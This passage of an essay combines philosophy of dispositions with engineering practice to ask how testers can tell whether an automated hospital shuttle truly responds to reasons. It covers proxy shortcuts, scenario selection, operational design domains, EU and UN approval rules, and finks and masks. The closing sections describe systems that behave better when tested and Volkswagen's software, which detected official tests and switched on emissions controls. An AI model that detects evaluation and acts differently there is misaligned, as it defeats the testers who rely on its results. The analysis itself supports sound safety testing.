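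Veluwenkamp's question of whether the reasons that matter are facts or states of mind also affects how we describe the jacket shuttle. Randolph Clarke raises the same question about Sartorio's theory that freedom depends on what actually causes an action. He imagines a person whose view of the world is utterly insane. Her actions may closely follow her beliefs and desires, but these are out of touch with what is true or worth wanting, and he doubts that she acts freely. Sartorio accepts that freedom arguably requires some contact with reality, and she thinks her theory can include this by requiring the causes of an action to form an understandable pattern of responsiveness.

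The shuttle could have the same problem. Suppose its software raises a flag marked "person ahead" whenever it detects a jacket, and the planner always brakes when the flag appears. The shuttle responds perfectly if we count the flag as its reason, but often doesn't respond at all if we count the person in the road as the reason. For a safety test we have to count the person, because the planner could brake for every flag and the shuttle could still run over someone without a jacket.

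Clarke and Sartorio also discuss what it means to act on the absence of a reason, which matters here because the shuttle mostly drives with nothing in its way. Clarke suggests that we can be sensitive to an absence without noticing it. It may be enough that we fail to recognise a reason because there is none, and act as we do as a result. On an empty road, a good shuttle carries on because there is nobody ahead, while the jacket shuttle does so because there is no jacket ahead, and the two behave identically. A month without incident on quiet roads is therefore very little evidence of which one we have.

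### Separating the person from the jacket

To find out, the testers can vary the person and the jacket independently. They could use a dummy for the person and, for the jacket alone, hang one from a thin wire across the road, where the shuttle could push it aside without harm. They would run each of the four combinations 100 times and count how often the shuttle brakes.

| | Bright jacket | No bright jacket |
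|---|---|---|
| Person | 98 | 41 |
| No person | 90 | 2 |

The yard trials covered only two of these cells, the person in a jacket (98) and the empty road (2), and those results look excellent. In the other two cells, the shuttle fails to brake for most people who aren't wearing a jacket and brakes for most jackets that nobody is wearing.

We can find the average effect of each feature by comparing runs that differ only in that feature. Adding a person raises the count by 8 when there is a jacket (from 90 to 98) and by 39 when there is not (from 2 to 41). Adding a jacket raises it by 57 when there is a person and by 88 when there is not.

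- Person: ½ × (8 + 39) = 23.5 points
- Jacket: ½ × (57 + 88) = 72.5 points

The two averages add up to 96, the difference between 98 and 2, because the 41 and the 90 enter the two calculations with opposite signs and cancel out. The trials in the yard therefore determine the total of the two effects but not how it divides between them. A shuttle that responded only to people, or only to jackets, could have produced the same 98 and 2.

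The person's average effect of 23.5 points may understate how well the shuttle detects people. When there is a jacket, a person adds only 8 points, but could not have added more than 10, because the jacket alone already makes the shuttle brake 90 times. The averages also give equal weight to missing a person and to braking for a jacket, though the first is far worse. The share of pedestrians the shuttle would brake for is more useful to the hospital than either average. If 5% of the people on the route wear bright jackets, that share is about 44% (0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 41).

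Both cells are needed to show that the shuttle is using the jacket as a proxy for the person. The jacket might make people easier to see, in which case the 41 would reflect weak cameras, but better visibility could not explain why the shuttle brakes for a jacket on a wire. It might brake for the jacket as a sensible precaution, since a bright jacket in the road often has somebody inside it, but that would not explain why it ignores most people who aren't wearing one.

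Even this shuttle is weakly reactive to reasons. It brakes 41 times for a person without a jacket and only twice when the road is empty, so at least some of the stops must be responses to the person. It fails at regular receptivity, because two people crossing at the same place give it equally good reason to stop, whatever they are wearing.

### Shortcuts in recent systems

Clothing also affects real braking systems, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 cars on a dummy that crossed the road at night in different clothes and under different lighting. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not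 slow down when the dummy wore reflective clothing, which people wear so that drivers will notice them.

These tests correspond to the top row of the table, because the dummy was present in every test. They show that clothing matters, but not whether any car would brake for the clothing alone. They also cover only three models, and the technology has been improving. The AASHTO Journal reports that in AAA's night tests, braking systems avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025.

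In machine learning, researchers call reliance on such patterns shortcut learning. *GridVQA-X* (2026) compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching him. The paper describes AI models that answer questions about a picture without using the picture, because the wording of the question makes one answer likely. Others connect a single word to an answer and ignore how the objects are arranged. A shuttle that relied on a similar shortcut might stop for every child, including one standing safely behind a fence.

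Testers can detect a shortcut by removing the input that the system is supposed to use. *PragMatch* (2026) reports that Chi and colleagues did this in 2025 with models that answer questions about diagrams, and that the models still did better than chance without the diagrams. Testers could similarly cover the shuttle's cameras. If the shuttle still braked at the hospital entrance, it would be responding to the place and not to the people there.

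Another way is to cross the fact with the proxy, as in the jacket test. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that receive a spoken or written instruction and a camera image. Suppose that in training the robot is always told "pick up the cup" when there is a blue cloth on the table, and "pick up the spoon" when there is a green one. The testers then ask for the cup when the cloth is green. If the robot reaches for the spoon, it is following the cloth. *When Listening Becomes Easier* defines a "shortcut rate", the percentage of all trials under unfamiliar conditions in which the robot attempts the task that matches the irrelevant cue. Unlike a success rate, this distinguishes a robot that goes for the spoon from one that tries to pick up the cup and drops it.

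Overall scores are still common, however. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing evaluations often do not separate answers based on an object from answers based on its usual background. According to the paper, models may keep relying on the background even when the object is missing.

Training can change which features a system relies on. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image classifiers on collections with built-in shortcuts, including one that links types of bird to particular backgrounds. Ordinary classifiers often concentrated on the background. Adding language guidance during training shifted their attention towards the bird and improved their results, including on pictures where the bird and the background conflicted. The results on those pictures are better evidence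 than the shift in attention, because a classifier could attend to the bird and still classify the picture by its background.

All these tests depend on somebody suspecting the right proxy. The engineers could think of the jackets because they were wearing them, but they might never think of the camera. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) is about image-processing models that can identify which camera took a picture. If most of the shuttle's training pictures of children came from one make of camera, the make could become a proxy for children, and nobody would see it by looking at the pictures. Explanations of the kind that helped the graduate students may not help here. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that they can fail when the misleading feature is invisible or unknown in advance.

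### When can the operator correct a proxy?

The shuttle's operator can also register a person, so the whole system need not rely on jackets as the software does. Suppose she watches the unedited video and stops the shuttle in time for 80% of the people the software misses. The shuttle would then stop for about 88 in 100 people without jackets, up from 41. She can do less about the jacket on the wire, because she can let the shuttle continue after a false stop but cannot prevent the sudden braking.

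Now suppose she watches ten shuttles and looks at a screen only when the software alerts her. If the alert comes from the same detector, it will miss the same people, and the number stays at 41. She may have excellent eyesight and judgment, but she now relies on the proxy too, because it determines what she sees. Something similar can happen if the software draws boxes around the people it detects and she learns to check only the boxes.

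Adding a human operator helps to the extent that she notices people the software misses. Testers can measure this by running the person-only trials with the operator at her usual desk and workload, and counting how often she stops the shuttle when the software does not. Showing that she is good at spotting people in general would not be enough. If she is tired and scans ten screens for bright colours, she may be very good at finding people in bright jackets and still add almost nothing to the software.

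People who see a machine's mistakes may not work out what is causing them. Ten of the 27 graduate students trusted the snow classifier even though they could see both of its errors and did not also have to stop a shuttle.

People do better with more time and the right information. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to improve the classifier of posts about religion. The workers saw which words had influenced its answers and marked the ones that seemed unrelated to the subject. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the classifier did much better on the web pages. At the shuttle company, this kind of correction is a job for the control room staff, who can study a week of recordings and ask why the shuttle stopped for one person and not another. But the workers could remove only the words that looked irrelevant to them.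 A bright jacket looks highly relevant to road safety, so the control room staff might well approve of a shuttle that responds to it.

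## Which counterfactual scenarios should the test include?

The shuttle that relied on bright jackets did almost perfectly in the yard, but on its route it would brake for fewer than half the people it met. The same shuttle would therefore pass a test that used only yard scenarios and fail one that used scenarios from its route. Someone has to decide which counterfactual scenarios count before anyone can judge whether a system responds to reasons.

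### Any scenario, the nearest one or a great variety

Fischer and Ravizza allow the widest range of scenarios. For weak reactivity, any scenario counts, however far-fetched, as long as the same mechanism operates, and one success is enough.

Nozick's conditionals concern a much smaller range of scenarios. On the standard account, which Coates and Swenson take from the philosopher David Lewis, "if there had been a child, the shuttle would have stopped" is true if the shuttle stops in the nearest scenario that contains a child, meaning the one most like what actually happened. Nearness depends on the size of the differences as well as their number. A scenario with one extra blade of grass on a lawn is very near. Now suppose a climber reaches the top of a cliff safely. In one alternative scenario, he slips and falls to his death. In another, he slips and a brief failure of gravity carries him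 to the top. The second has the same outcome as what actually happened, but the first is nearer, because breaking a law of nature is a very large difference.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state tracking in Nozick's terms but want the right response in a great variety of scenarios. They do not say how varied the scenarios must be, and they expect the required level of responsiveness to depend on the setting. For example, a service robot in a hospital should be more responsive to people's distress than one in a shop.

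The same shuttle can pass or fail depending on which of these ranges the test uses. Imagine a version that relies on cameras and detects children well, except for a few minutes each evening when the sun shines straight into the lens. One evening it sets off into the sun with nobody nearby, and the testers want to know whether it would have stayed put for a child. If any scenario counts, it passes because it would have stayed put at noon. If only the nearest scenario with a child counts, it fails because the sun is still in the lens. If the testers try 100 combinations of light, weather and position, and only three have low sun, it gets 97 right and probably passes.

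Now imagine a cheaper version that detects children only in bright daylight, and start from a departure at noon.

| | Any scenario | Nearest scenario | Great variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only in low sun, setting off in the evening | Pass | Fail | Pass, if three misses in 100 are acceptable |
| Works only in bright daylight, setting off at noon | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The choice of scenarios can change the verdict on a person too. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, whose depression kept her on the couch when she had promised to collect a friend from the airport. She would have left her apartment for a fire or a million dollars, so she is weakly reactive. But she still doesn't go in scenarios that keep the promise and change as little else as possible. Her friend Thomas broke the same promise to watch a film he had seen many times, and a slightly duller film might have been enough to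 get him to the airport.

For the shuttle, the widest range of scenarios is useful mainly for finding systems that cannot react at all, such as one with a disconnected stop button. The nearest scenarios suit an investigation, because investigators start from one event and want to know what would have changed it. These scenarios are much less useful for deciding whether to let a shuttle into service, because nobody knows in advance when a child will crouch in front of it.

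Testing the nearest scenarios still requires a great variety of them. Over a year the shuttle will make thousands of departures, in sun, rain and darkness, and each has its own nearest scenario with a child in it. Testers who cannot predict which departure will matter have to cover them all. The test should include the scenarios that are close to some run the shuttle can be expected to make, so testers can leave out a child on a road with no gravity.

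However, testers cannot judge by eye how close a counterfactual scenario is to the actual one. Two departures ten minutes apart may look alike to a person but be very different for a camera if the sun comes out from behind a roof in between. Coates and Swenson accept that we have to judge similarity as a whole, and that what counts as a minor difference depends on the context. For a machine, that context includes how its sensors work. Testers therefore need to list the conditions that could affect the system, with help from people who know its hardware.

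### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The testers hold the configuration fixed in every scenario. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, applies this requirement in several ways. The manufacturer gives the relevant software an identification number that shows which version the approval covers. If testers have to modify the system to test it, they must make sure that the modification does not affect the results. They also may not change the vehicle's load once a test has begun.

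The most obvious thing to vary is the reason-giving fact, such as whether a child is in front of the shuttle. If the shuttle behaves the same way with and without her, it isn't responding to her.

Testers should also vary facts that ought to make no difference, such as the colour of her coat, or they may repeat the mistake of the yard trials.

Testers need to take the most care when varying the state of the people in the system, because staffing and standing rules belong to the configuration, which stays fixed. If each operator watches ten shuttles, testers keep that number but can vary how many of the ten need her attention when the child appears, how long she has been at her desk, which screen she is looking at and what messages she receives. The system should still stop for the child if the control room asked her that morning to make up lost time.

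The instructions given to participants can change what a result means. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a driving-simulator study, told drivers beforehand that the automation was still in development, that it might cause collisions and that they would need to step in when it behaved unsafely. Its results therefore describe people who expect trouble. A driver who has heard a car dealer praise the automation may pay less attention.

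The most extreme variation is to remove the operator. The European Commission's rules allow for a remote operator who, much like the shuttle's, can ask the vehicle to stop safely but may not drive it. They give the operator's absence as an example of a critical situation that the approval authority has to check. Testers could leave the operator's chair empty, put a child in the road and see whether anything else in the system stops the shuttle.

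### Contrast pairs

Testers can find out what a system responds to by using contrast pairs, which are pairs of scenarios that differ in only one fact. The output should change if that fact is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and stay the same if the fact is irrelevant or is something the system is supposed to cope with.

| What differs | Scenario A | Scenario B | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
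| Reason-giving fact | Nobody in front of the shuttle | Child in front of the shuttle | Leaves in A, stays in B |
| Irrelevant fact | Child in a red coat | Child in a blue coat | Stays in both |
| State of the people | Child, operator watching | Child, operator busy with another shuttle | Stays in both |

Both kinds of result are necessary, because a shuttle that never moved would get the last two rows right. Nozick's two conditionals are likewise both necessary.

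EU law already includes some contrast pairs, though not under that name. The European Commission's list of tests includes pedestrian crossings with and without pedestrians. It also requires the vehicle to avoid a person in its lane and forbids it from braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), gives an even clearer example for self-parking cars. Testers place a small object close to a car that is about to set off, and the car must not move. Then they remove the object. In another test, they put the object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or near the top of a ramp, and the car must stop, then continue once the path is clear.

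Even this pair differs in more than the object, because time passes between the two steps. A car that always waited ten seconds before moving would pass the first test if the testers removed the object within ten seconds. They could detect this by leaving the object in place for several minutes in another run. Testers can rarely change exactly one fact. A child also casts a shadow, which might be what the camera detects, so the testers may need another pair in which something else casts a similar shadow.

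Contrast pairs can also miss failures that happen only when two conditions occur together. Suppose the scanner misses children in heavy rain, and the operator misses them when she is busy with another shuttle. The testers start with a child on a dry day and an attentive operator, and the shuttle stops. They add heavy rain, and the operator stops it. They go back to dry weather and make the operator busy, and the scanner stops it. The shuttle stops in all three scenarios, so neither comparison with the starting scenario reveals a problem, but in heavy rain with a busy operator it would hit the child.

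The testers therefore have to change some conditions together. Three conditions with two values each give only eight combinations, but ten give 1,024, and many conditions have more than two values. The best combinations to test are those that disable two safeguards at once, which the testers can find by asking what each component relies on. The European Commission's rules require the authority to choose different combinations of values for conditions such as the vehicle's speed, the type of obstacle and the curve of the lane, and to make sure the combinations cover enough of the possible conditions.

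### The operational design domain

It would be unreasonable to fail this shuttle for getting stuck in a metre of snow if it never runs in snow. Engineers set the shuttle's limits in its operational design domain, which may specify the area, the weather, the time of day, and the kinds of roads and traffic that must be present or absent. The shuttle's domain might be the road between the station and the hospital, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., at up to 30 km/h, with no snow or ice.

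A domain makes "a great variety" manageable, because testers can go through its conditions one by one and ask which reasons might arise in each. But the company can also use the domain to avoid difficult tests. If the domain excludes rain, the testers will not find out that the scanner misses children in rain.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' moral operational design domain addresses part of this problem by also covering what the system ought to do. The shuttle's technical domain might list darkness and light rain, while its moral domain might list the confused patients who sometimes wander into the road. Testers can use the technical domain to choose the conditions and the moral domain to choose which reasons to test under those conditions.

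Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define the moral domain explicitly and to build in ways of keeping the system inside it. Engineers can already enforce some physical limits this way. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily express them as numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundaries to stay blurred. They think people have to judge in context whether a system is within its moral domain, when it should leave that domain, and whether to use the system at all.

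If they are right, testers should not delete every scenario outside the technical domain. Suppose the shuttle is blocking an ambulance and could let it pass only by driving onto an empty pavement, which its domain forbids. There is a strong reason to move, and somebody may have to decide quickly whether that reason justifies an exception. The test should include this scenario even if the right output is to stop and call the operator, because testers need to know whether she would get the call and what she could then do.

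### Does a fence make the shuttle more responsive?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. They argue that designers can improve control by removing morally difficult situations as well as by making the machine better at handling them.

Suppose ten cyclists a day cross the path of the shuttle whose side cameras detect them but cannot make it brake. The city then builds a fence that reduces this to one cyclist a month. The shuttle now meets about 300 times fewer cyclists, which is a large gain in safety. But the fence does not change the shuttle's configuration, so its dispositions stay the same, and it will respond to any cyclist who gets through exactly as it did before.

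The answer changes if we include the city's planners and the road in the system. The planners built the fence because cyclists were in danger, and presumably would not have built it on a road that cyclists never used. In this sense the larger system did respond to the reason, although it responded once, when the planners decided to build the fence, and not each time a cyclist appeared. This seems a perfectly good way to respond to a danger, just as a zoo can protect its visitors by building cages.

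The fence changes what needs testing. The testers now have to find out whether it keeps cyclists out, what happens where it has a gap, and whether anyone would notice if a lorry knocked part of it down. They also need at least a few scenarios with a cyclist inside the fence, since some will get in. As part of a moral domain, somebody also has to ask whether it is fair for cyclists to lose a road because a machine cannot brake for them.

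Suppose the company had instead just written "no cyclists" in the domain, while ten a day still crossed the road. The shuttle would not be tested with cyclists, but nobody would be any safer. So testers should accept an exclusion only if something enforces it, and they should test whatever does. A fence might enforce "no cyclists", and a sensor that stops the service when the rain gets too heavy might enforce "no heavy rain".

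### Common scenarios or serious ones?

Testers can choose scenarios within the domain by how often they occur or by how much is at stake. Suppose the shuttle makes 10,000 departures a year, and a child is crouching in front of it at two of them. A shuttle that never detected children would still do the right thing at 99.98% of departures. If testers chose scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, almost every scenario would have an empty road.

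If they choose scenarios by what is at stake, they will include the child many times, along with other rare emergencies. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* did this with human drivers. In every trial with automation, the simulated car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the crash. No real car fails that often, but drivers spent only about 14 minutes on the main trials and might not have had to prevent a crash in 14 minutes of ordinary traffic.

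The disadvantage of frequent emergencies is that people learn to expect them. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position so that drivers could not learn where the danger would be, but drivers could still learn to expect danger in every trial. The shuttle's scanner will probably respond the same way to the first child of the day and the fiftieth, but an operator who has just seen 49 children will be much more alert than one who has watched empty roads all morning. When the operator is part of the test, the testers therefore have to place a few emergencies in long, dull shifts, which takes far more time.

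Frequency still matters when the testers decide what their results mean for the public. If f is how many times a year a type of scenario occurs, m is the share of those occasions on which the system fails, and h is the harm that one failure does, then

expected harm per year = the sum of f × m × h over all types of scenario.

Suppose 500 patients a year run for the shuttle, and it leaves without 20% of those it should have waited for, causing 100 missed appointments. If it also fails to stop for 5% of the two children a year, it will hit a child about once in ten years. Most people would think the collisions far worse than the missed appointments, but in the formula, how much worse depends on the values of h, which somebody has to choose. The values of f are also least certain for the rarest events. It is therefore better to choose scenarios by what is at stake and use frequencies only when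 adding up the results.

EU law combines the two approaches. The European Commission's rules require manufacturers to show that the system will not increase risk compared with vehicles driven by people, both overall and in each type of scenario that matters to safety. If a shuttle prevented many minor bumps but hit more cyclists than a human driver would, it might meet the overall requirement but would fail the one for scenarios involving cyclists.

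### What the rules require

The EU regulation of 2022 is in force and covers vehicles on fixed routes, like the shuttle. It divides scenarios into nominal (normal traffic), critical (including very unlikely conditions and poor visibility), and failure scenarios (part of the system breaks down). Manufacturers must derive scenarios from the operational design domain, document how they did so, and consider foreseeable situations that no database has yet recorded. The regulation also sets a minimum list of physical tests, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The shuttle with the unconnected side cameras would presumably fail the cyclist test.

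Under the regulation, a listed scenario that lies outside the vehicle's domain "shall not be taken into consideration", and the authority may add only scenarios within it. This is sensible for a vehicle that really will never meet a cyclist, but it makes the choice of scenarios depend heavily on how the manufacturer describes the domain and how carefully the authority checks that description.

The March 2026 amendment keeps most of these rules and adds detailed tests for automated valet parking. It prepares the way for companies to sell such cars in unlimited numbers. Previously, special approval limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list, according to the domain, and the authority can require more.

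The UN's rules are newer. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, including a shared method of validation, in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements because the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the older one. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The UN Regulation applies to buses as well as cars, so it could cover the shuttle.

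Under these rules, manufacturers test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. An independent assessor then runs confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors should choose the scenarios for these tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it as allowing scenarios within the domain, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could then put a cyclist in front of a shuttle whose domain excludes cyclists, which would improve on the EU's list of tests.

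The engineering association SAE made related proposals about the draft that month. One, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would let assessors point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. Another describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, a narrower task than deciding what the manufacturer should have tested. Guidance on applying the rules was also still a draft that spring.

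Some countries are adding more specific requirements. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that China has finished drafting a mandatory national standard that includes standardised test scenarios. The standard was awaiting approval in June 2026. In France, the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2025) describes an approach that aims both to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations and to set about ten essential scenarios that every system must face.

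The international standard ISO 34502, first published in 2022, gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety during development. It would be little help with the shuttle. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* states that the standard applies to limited-access highways, which exclude the streets where a shuttle meets patients and cyclists. The standard also leaves out misuse and the human-machine interface, so it does not cover the operator's screen.

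### Can testers choose scenarios until the system passes?

A sceptic may say that the test measures only the testers' choices, since the verdict depends on the scenarios they pick. A company could make all three shuttles pass by testing the jacket shuttle only in the yard, the camera shuttle only at noon, and the shuttle with the unconnected side cameras only behind a fence. A hostile tester could make any system fail by adding scenarios with children hidden behind hedges until the system hit one.

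Whether the shuttle would brake for a cyclist on a wet evening is a fact that does not depend on who asks. Testers can manipulate the single verdict they draw from many such facts, but they can make this harder by fixing the set of scenarios in advance, describing it in terms of reasons, and leaving the choice to someone other than the developer.

Fixing the set of scenarios in advance stops people from dismissing a failure afterwards by claiming that the scenario was unrealistic or outside the domain. Testers will sometimes learn about a danger that nobody had considered, so they could be allowed to add scenarios after seeing results, but never to remove any. Adding many easy scenarios could still improve an average, so they should report the results for each type of reason separately.

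A set described in terms of reasons starts with entries such as "a person in the shuttle's path, far enough ahead for it to stop". If the list contained only "a dummy 1.2 metres tall, 15 metres ahead, in daylight", a developer could prepare the shuttle for that dummy and neglect everyone else. Standardised scenarios make vehicles easier to compare, but they carry this risk if their details are public and never change. A good compromise is to publish the reasons and the range of conditions, and let an assessor choose the exact positions, clothes and lighting shortly before the test. The EU's rules partly do this by letting the authority choose the combinations of values.

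Someone independent of the developer also has to set the domain and the definitions, because a developer who controls them can shape the result without choosing the scenarios. In the EU's parking tests, testers place a small object near the car to represent the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. A manufacturer whose car could not detect toddlers might specify something larger, and the car would pass. The same rules require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority can ask for additional scenarios, so an official who thought of it could still insist on a toddler-sized dummy. It would be safer to start with the people who use car parks and require the manufacturer to justify leaving any of them out.

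An outside assessor can be careless or biased too, and may know less about the system than its developer. The developer should therefore be able to propose scenarios and object to unfair ones, as long as somebody else decides and gives reasons in writing. Patients, cyclists and hospital staff should also be able to propose scenarios, since they are likely to know of dangers that neither the developer nor the assessor has seen.

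## What if the test itself, or a safeguard, hides how the system would respond?

Even with a fair set of scenarios, a test can give the wrong answer. The shuttle may behave better than usual because somebody is testing it. Or it may have everything it needs to stop for a child but fail to stop because another device interferes. In such cases, "it would respond if we tested it" can be true while "it is disposed to respond" is false, or the reverse, even though it is natural to treat them as the same claim, as when we call salt soluble because it would dissolve in water.

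### Finks, masks and mimics

Many philosophers used to define dispositions by treating the two claims as equivalent. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis, on which something is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. On this view, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if somebody struck it.

Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis. Martin's main example is the electro-fink, a machine connected to an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink makes a dead wire live the moment a conductor touches it, so the wire would conduct even though it is dead until then. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead on contact, so a wire that is live now would not conduct.

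A fink is anything that, like this machine, creates or removes a disposition under the conditions that would test it. Martin's machine acts instantly, which sounds like magic, but Lewis points out that a fink only has to be quick. Electrocuting someone takes a certain current for a certain time, so an ordinary circuit-breaker can prevent it by cutting the current partway through.

A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A fragile glass in thick packing has the same structure as any other fragile glass, but it would survive a blow. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In Lewis's example, striking a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound, and a man called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it hardly seems fragile.

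| | Disposition before the test | Disposition during the test | Expected response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire, electro-fink on reverse cycle | Present | Lost | No |
| Fragile glass in packing | Present | Kept | No |
| Dead wire, electro-fink | Absent | Gained | Yes |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | Absent | Still absent | Yes |

### Lewis's repair

Lewis wanted to keep a conditional in the definition but choose a better one. He starts from a disposition's causal basis, the property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass, this might be its molecular structure. He then imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. If this glass were struck, it would lose its causal basis, but if it were struck *and kept its basis*, it would break. Both statements are true because the second concerns a more far-fetched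 scenario. Lewis builds his definition on the second, in four steps.

1. The thing has some property B at time t. B must be intrinsic, which means that it concerns the thing itself and not its surroundings.
2. Suppose that stimulus s arrives at t, and that the thing keeps B until a later time t′, long enough for B to do its work.
3. In that case, s and the thing's having B would together cause response r.
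4. B must be everything that the thing's own intrinsic properties contribute to causing r.

A thing is disposed at t to give r in response to s if and only if it has a property B that meets these conditions.

The first step keeps a thing from being credited with a disposition that belongs to something else. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition to hurt Willie's attackers belongs to the brother. The second step deals with finks that remove a disposition, such as the sorcerer, and the third with finks that create one. The dead wire would conduct on contact while keeping its colour, so without the word "cause" its colour could count as B. The fourth step excludes a glass that has only half of what it needs to be fragile and would gain the other half when struck.

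Masks are still a problem for Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. The packed glass would keep its structure throughout a blow and still not break, so the definition implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. The Hater is also a problem, because the dish's structure produces the sound that brings him and so helps to cause the breaking.

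Lewis replies that these cases only show we described the stimulus or the response carelessly. A poison is a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and a fragile thing breaks by a direct and standard process that doesn't involve an angry man. But the reply about masks conflicts with his claim that dispositions are intrinsic, because if the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck and an identical unpacked glass is, the disposition depends on the packing.

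In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn objects that nobody could list everything that might interfere. Even a complete list might not be enough. If the laws of nature involve chance, a glass could break on one drop and survive another in exactly the same conditions.

*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) distinguishes global abilities, which concern a wide range of circumstances, from local abilities, which concern particular ones. For testers, this distinction is more useful than a perfect definition. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is present, so she has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing with her aunt there. Similarly, a shuttle might be disposed to stop for children in general but not when its operator is busy. Parents would want to know about that exception, and a report of only the general disposition would leave it out.

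### When the operator looks away

Suppose only the operator can stop the shuttle for a child 20 metres ahead. If she is watching, the shuttle stops after a little over 16 metres. If looking at her phone delays her by one second, the shuttle hits the child at about 12 km/h. If it delays her by two, the shuttle hits the child at its full 20 km/h. She still has the eyesight, judgment and training to stop it, but the phone masks that ability.

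Turyn (2026) argues in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that masks come in degrees. A glass in thin bubble wrap may crack where one in thick wrap only chips, and one second of distraction masks an ability less than two seconds do. Turyn also suggests when a mask excuses someone. A paramedic whom someone else handcuffed to a streetlight is not to blame for failing to save a dying person nearby, but a paramedic who handcuffed himself there to avoid helping is. An operator who chooses to watch television during her shift is more like the second paramedic, while one whose employer gives her ten busy screens is more like the first.

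A mask can also go unnoticed in a test because something else compensates for it. Turyn imagines a golfer whose well-aimed putt is heading for the hole when a gust of wind knocks it off course and a jet of water from a sprinkler knocks it back. Similarly, suppose the operator is looking at her phone when the dummy appears, and a manager who has come to watch the test coughs. The operator looks up and stops the shuttle in time. The test is recorded as a success, but without the manager the shuttle would have hit the dummy.

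### When the shuttle hands over control

A hand-over triggered by danger can act as a fink. Suppose the planner can brake within half a second, but must hand control to the operator whenever it cannot classify an obstacle. A child in a dragon costume runs out 10 metres ahead. The planner cannot classify her, so it hands over and stops sending commands. The operator needs two seconds to respond, and the shuttle hits the child at full speed. A moment earlier, the software could have braked for an obstacle at that distance. The child's appearance removed this capacity, just as contact with a conductor makes the live wire dead. Uber's software in Tempe did something similar when it detected an emergency and then suppressed braking for one second.

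The whole system can still respond after a hand-over. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would lose one causal basis for its fragility but immediately gain another, so it would still break. In a good hand-over, the operator likewise takes over the capacity to stop while there is still time to use it. If the child in the costume were 20 metres away, the operator could stop the shuttle in time. The same rule is therefore harmless at 20 metres but disastrous at 10, and a test at only 20 metres would not reveal the problem.

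Engineers also use finks and masks on purpose, to keep dangerous dispositions from taking effect. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe a fire in a fireplace that could burn down the house if it got too hot. A sprinkler that puts out the fire is a fink, because it removes the fire's disposition to spread. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire keeps burning behind them. Such safeguards are useful, but they can hide how much depends on them. If the operator catches every child the scanner misses, the shuttle will pass its tests, and nobody may notice the scanner's fault until she misses one too.

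### Volkswagen's emissions software

A well-known mimic in engineering is the software that Volkswagen installed to pass American emissions tests. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a company needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every car it sells in the United States, which requires meeting emission standards. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test.

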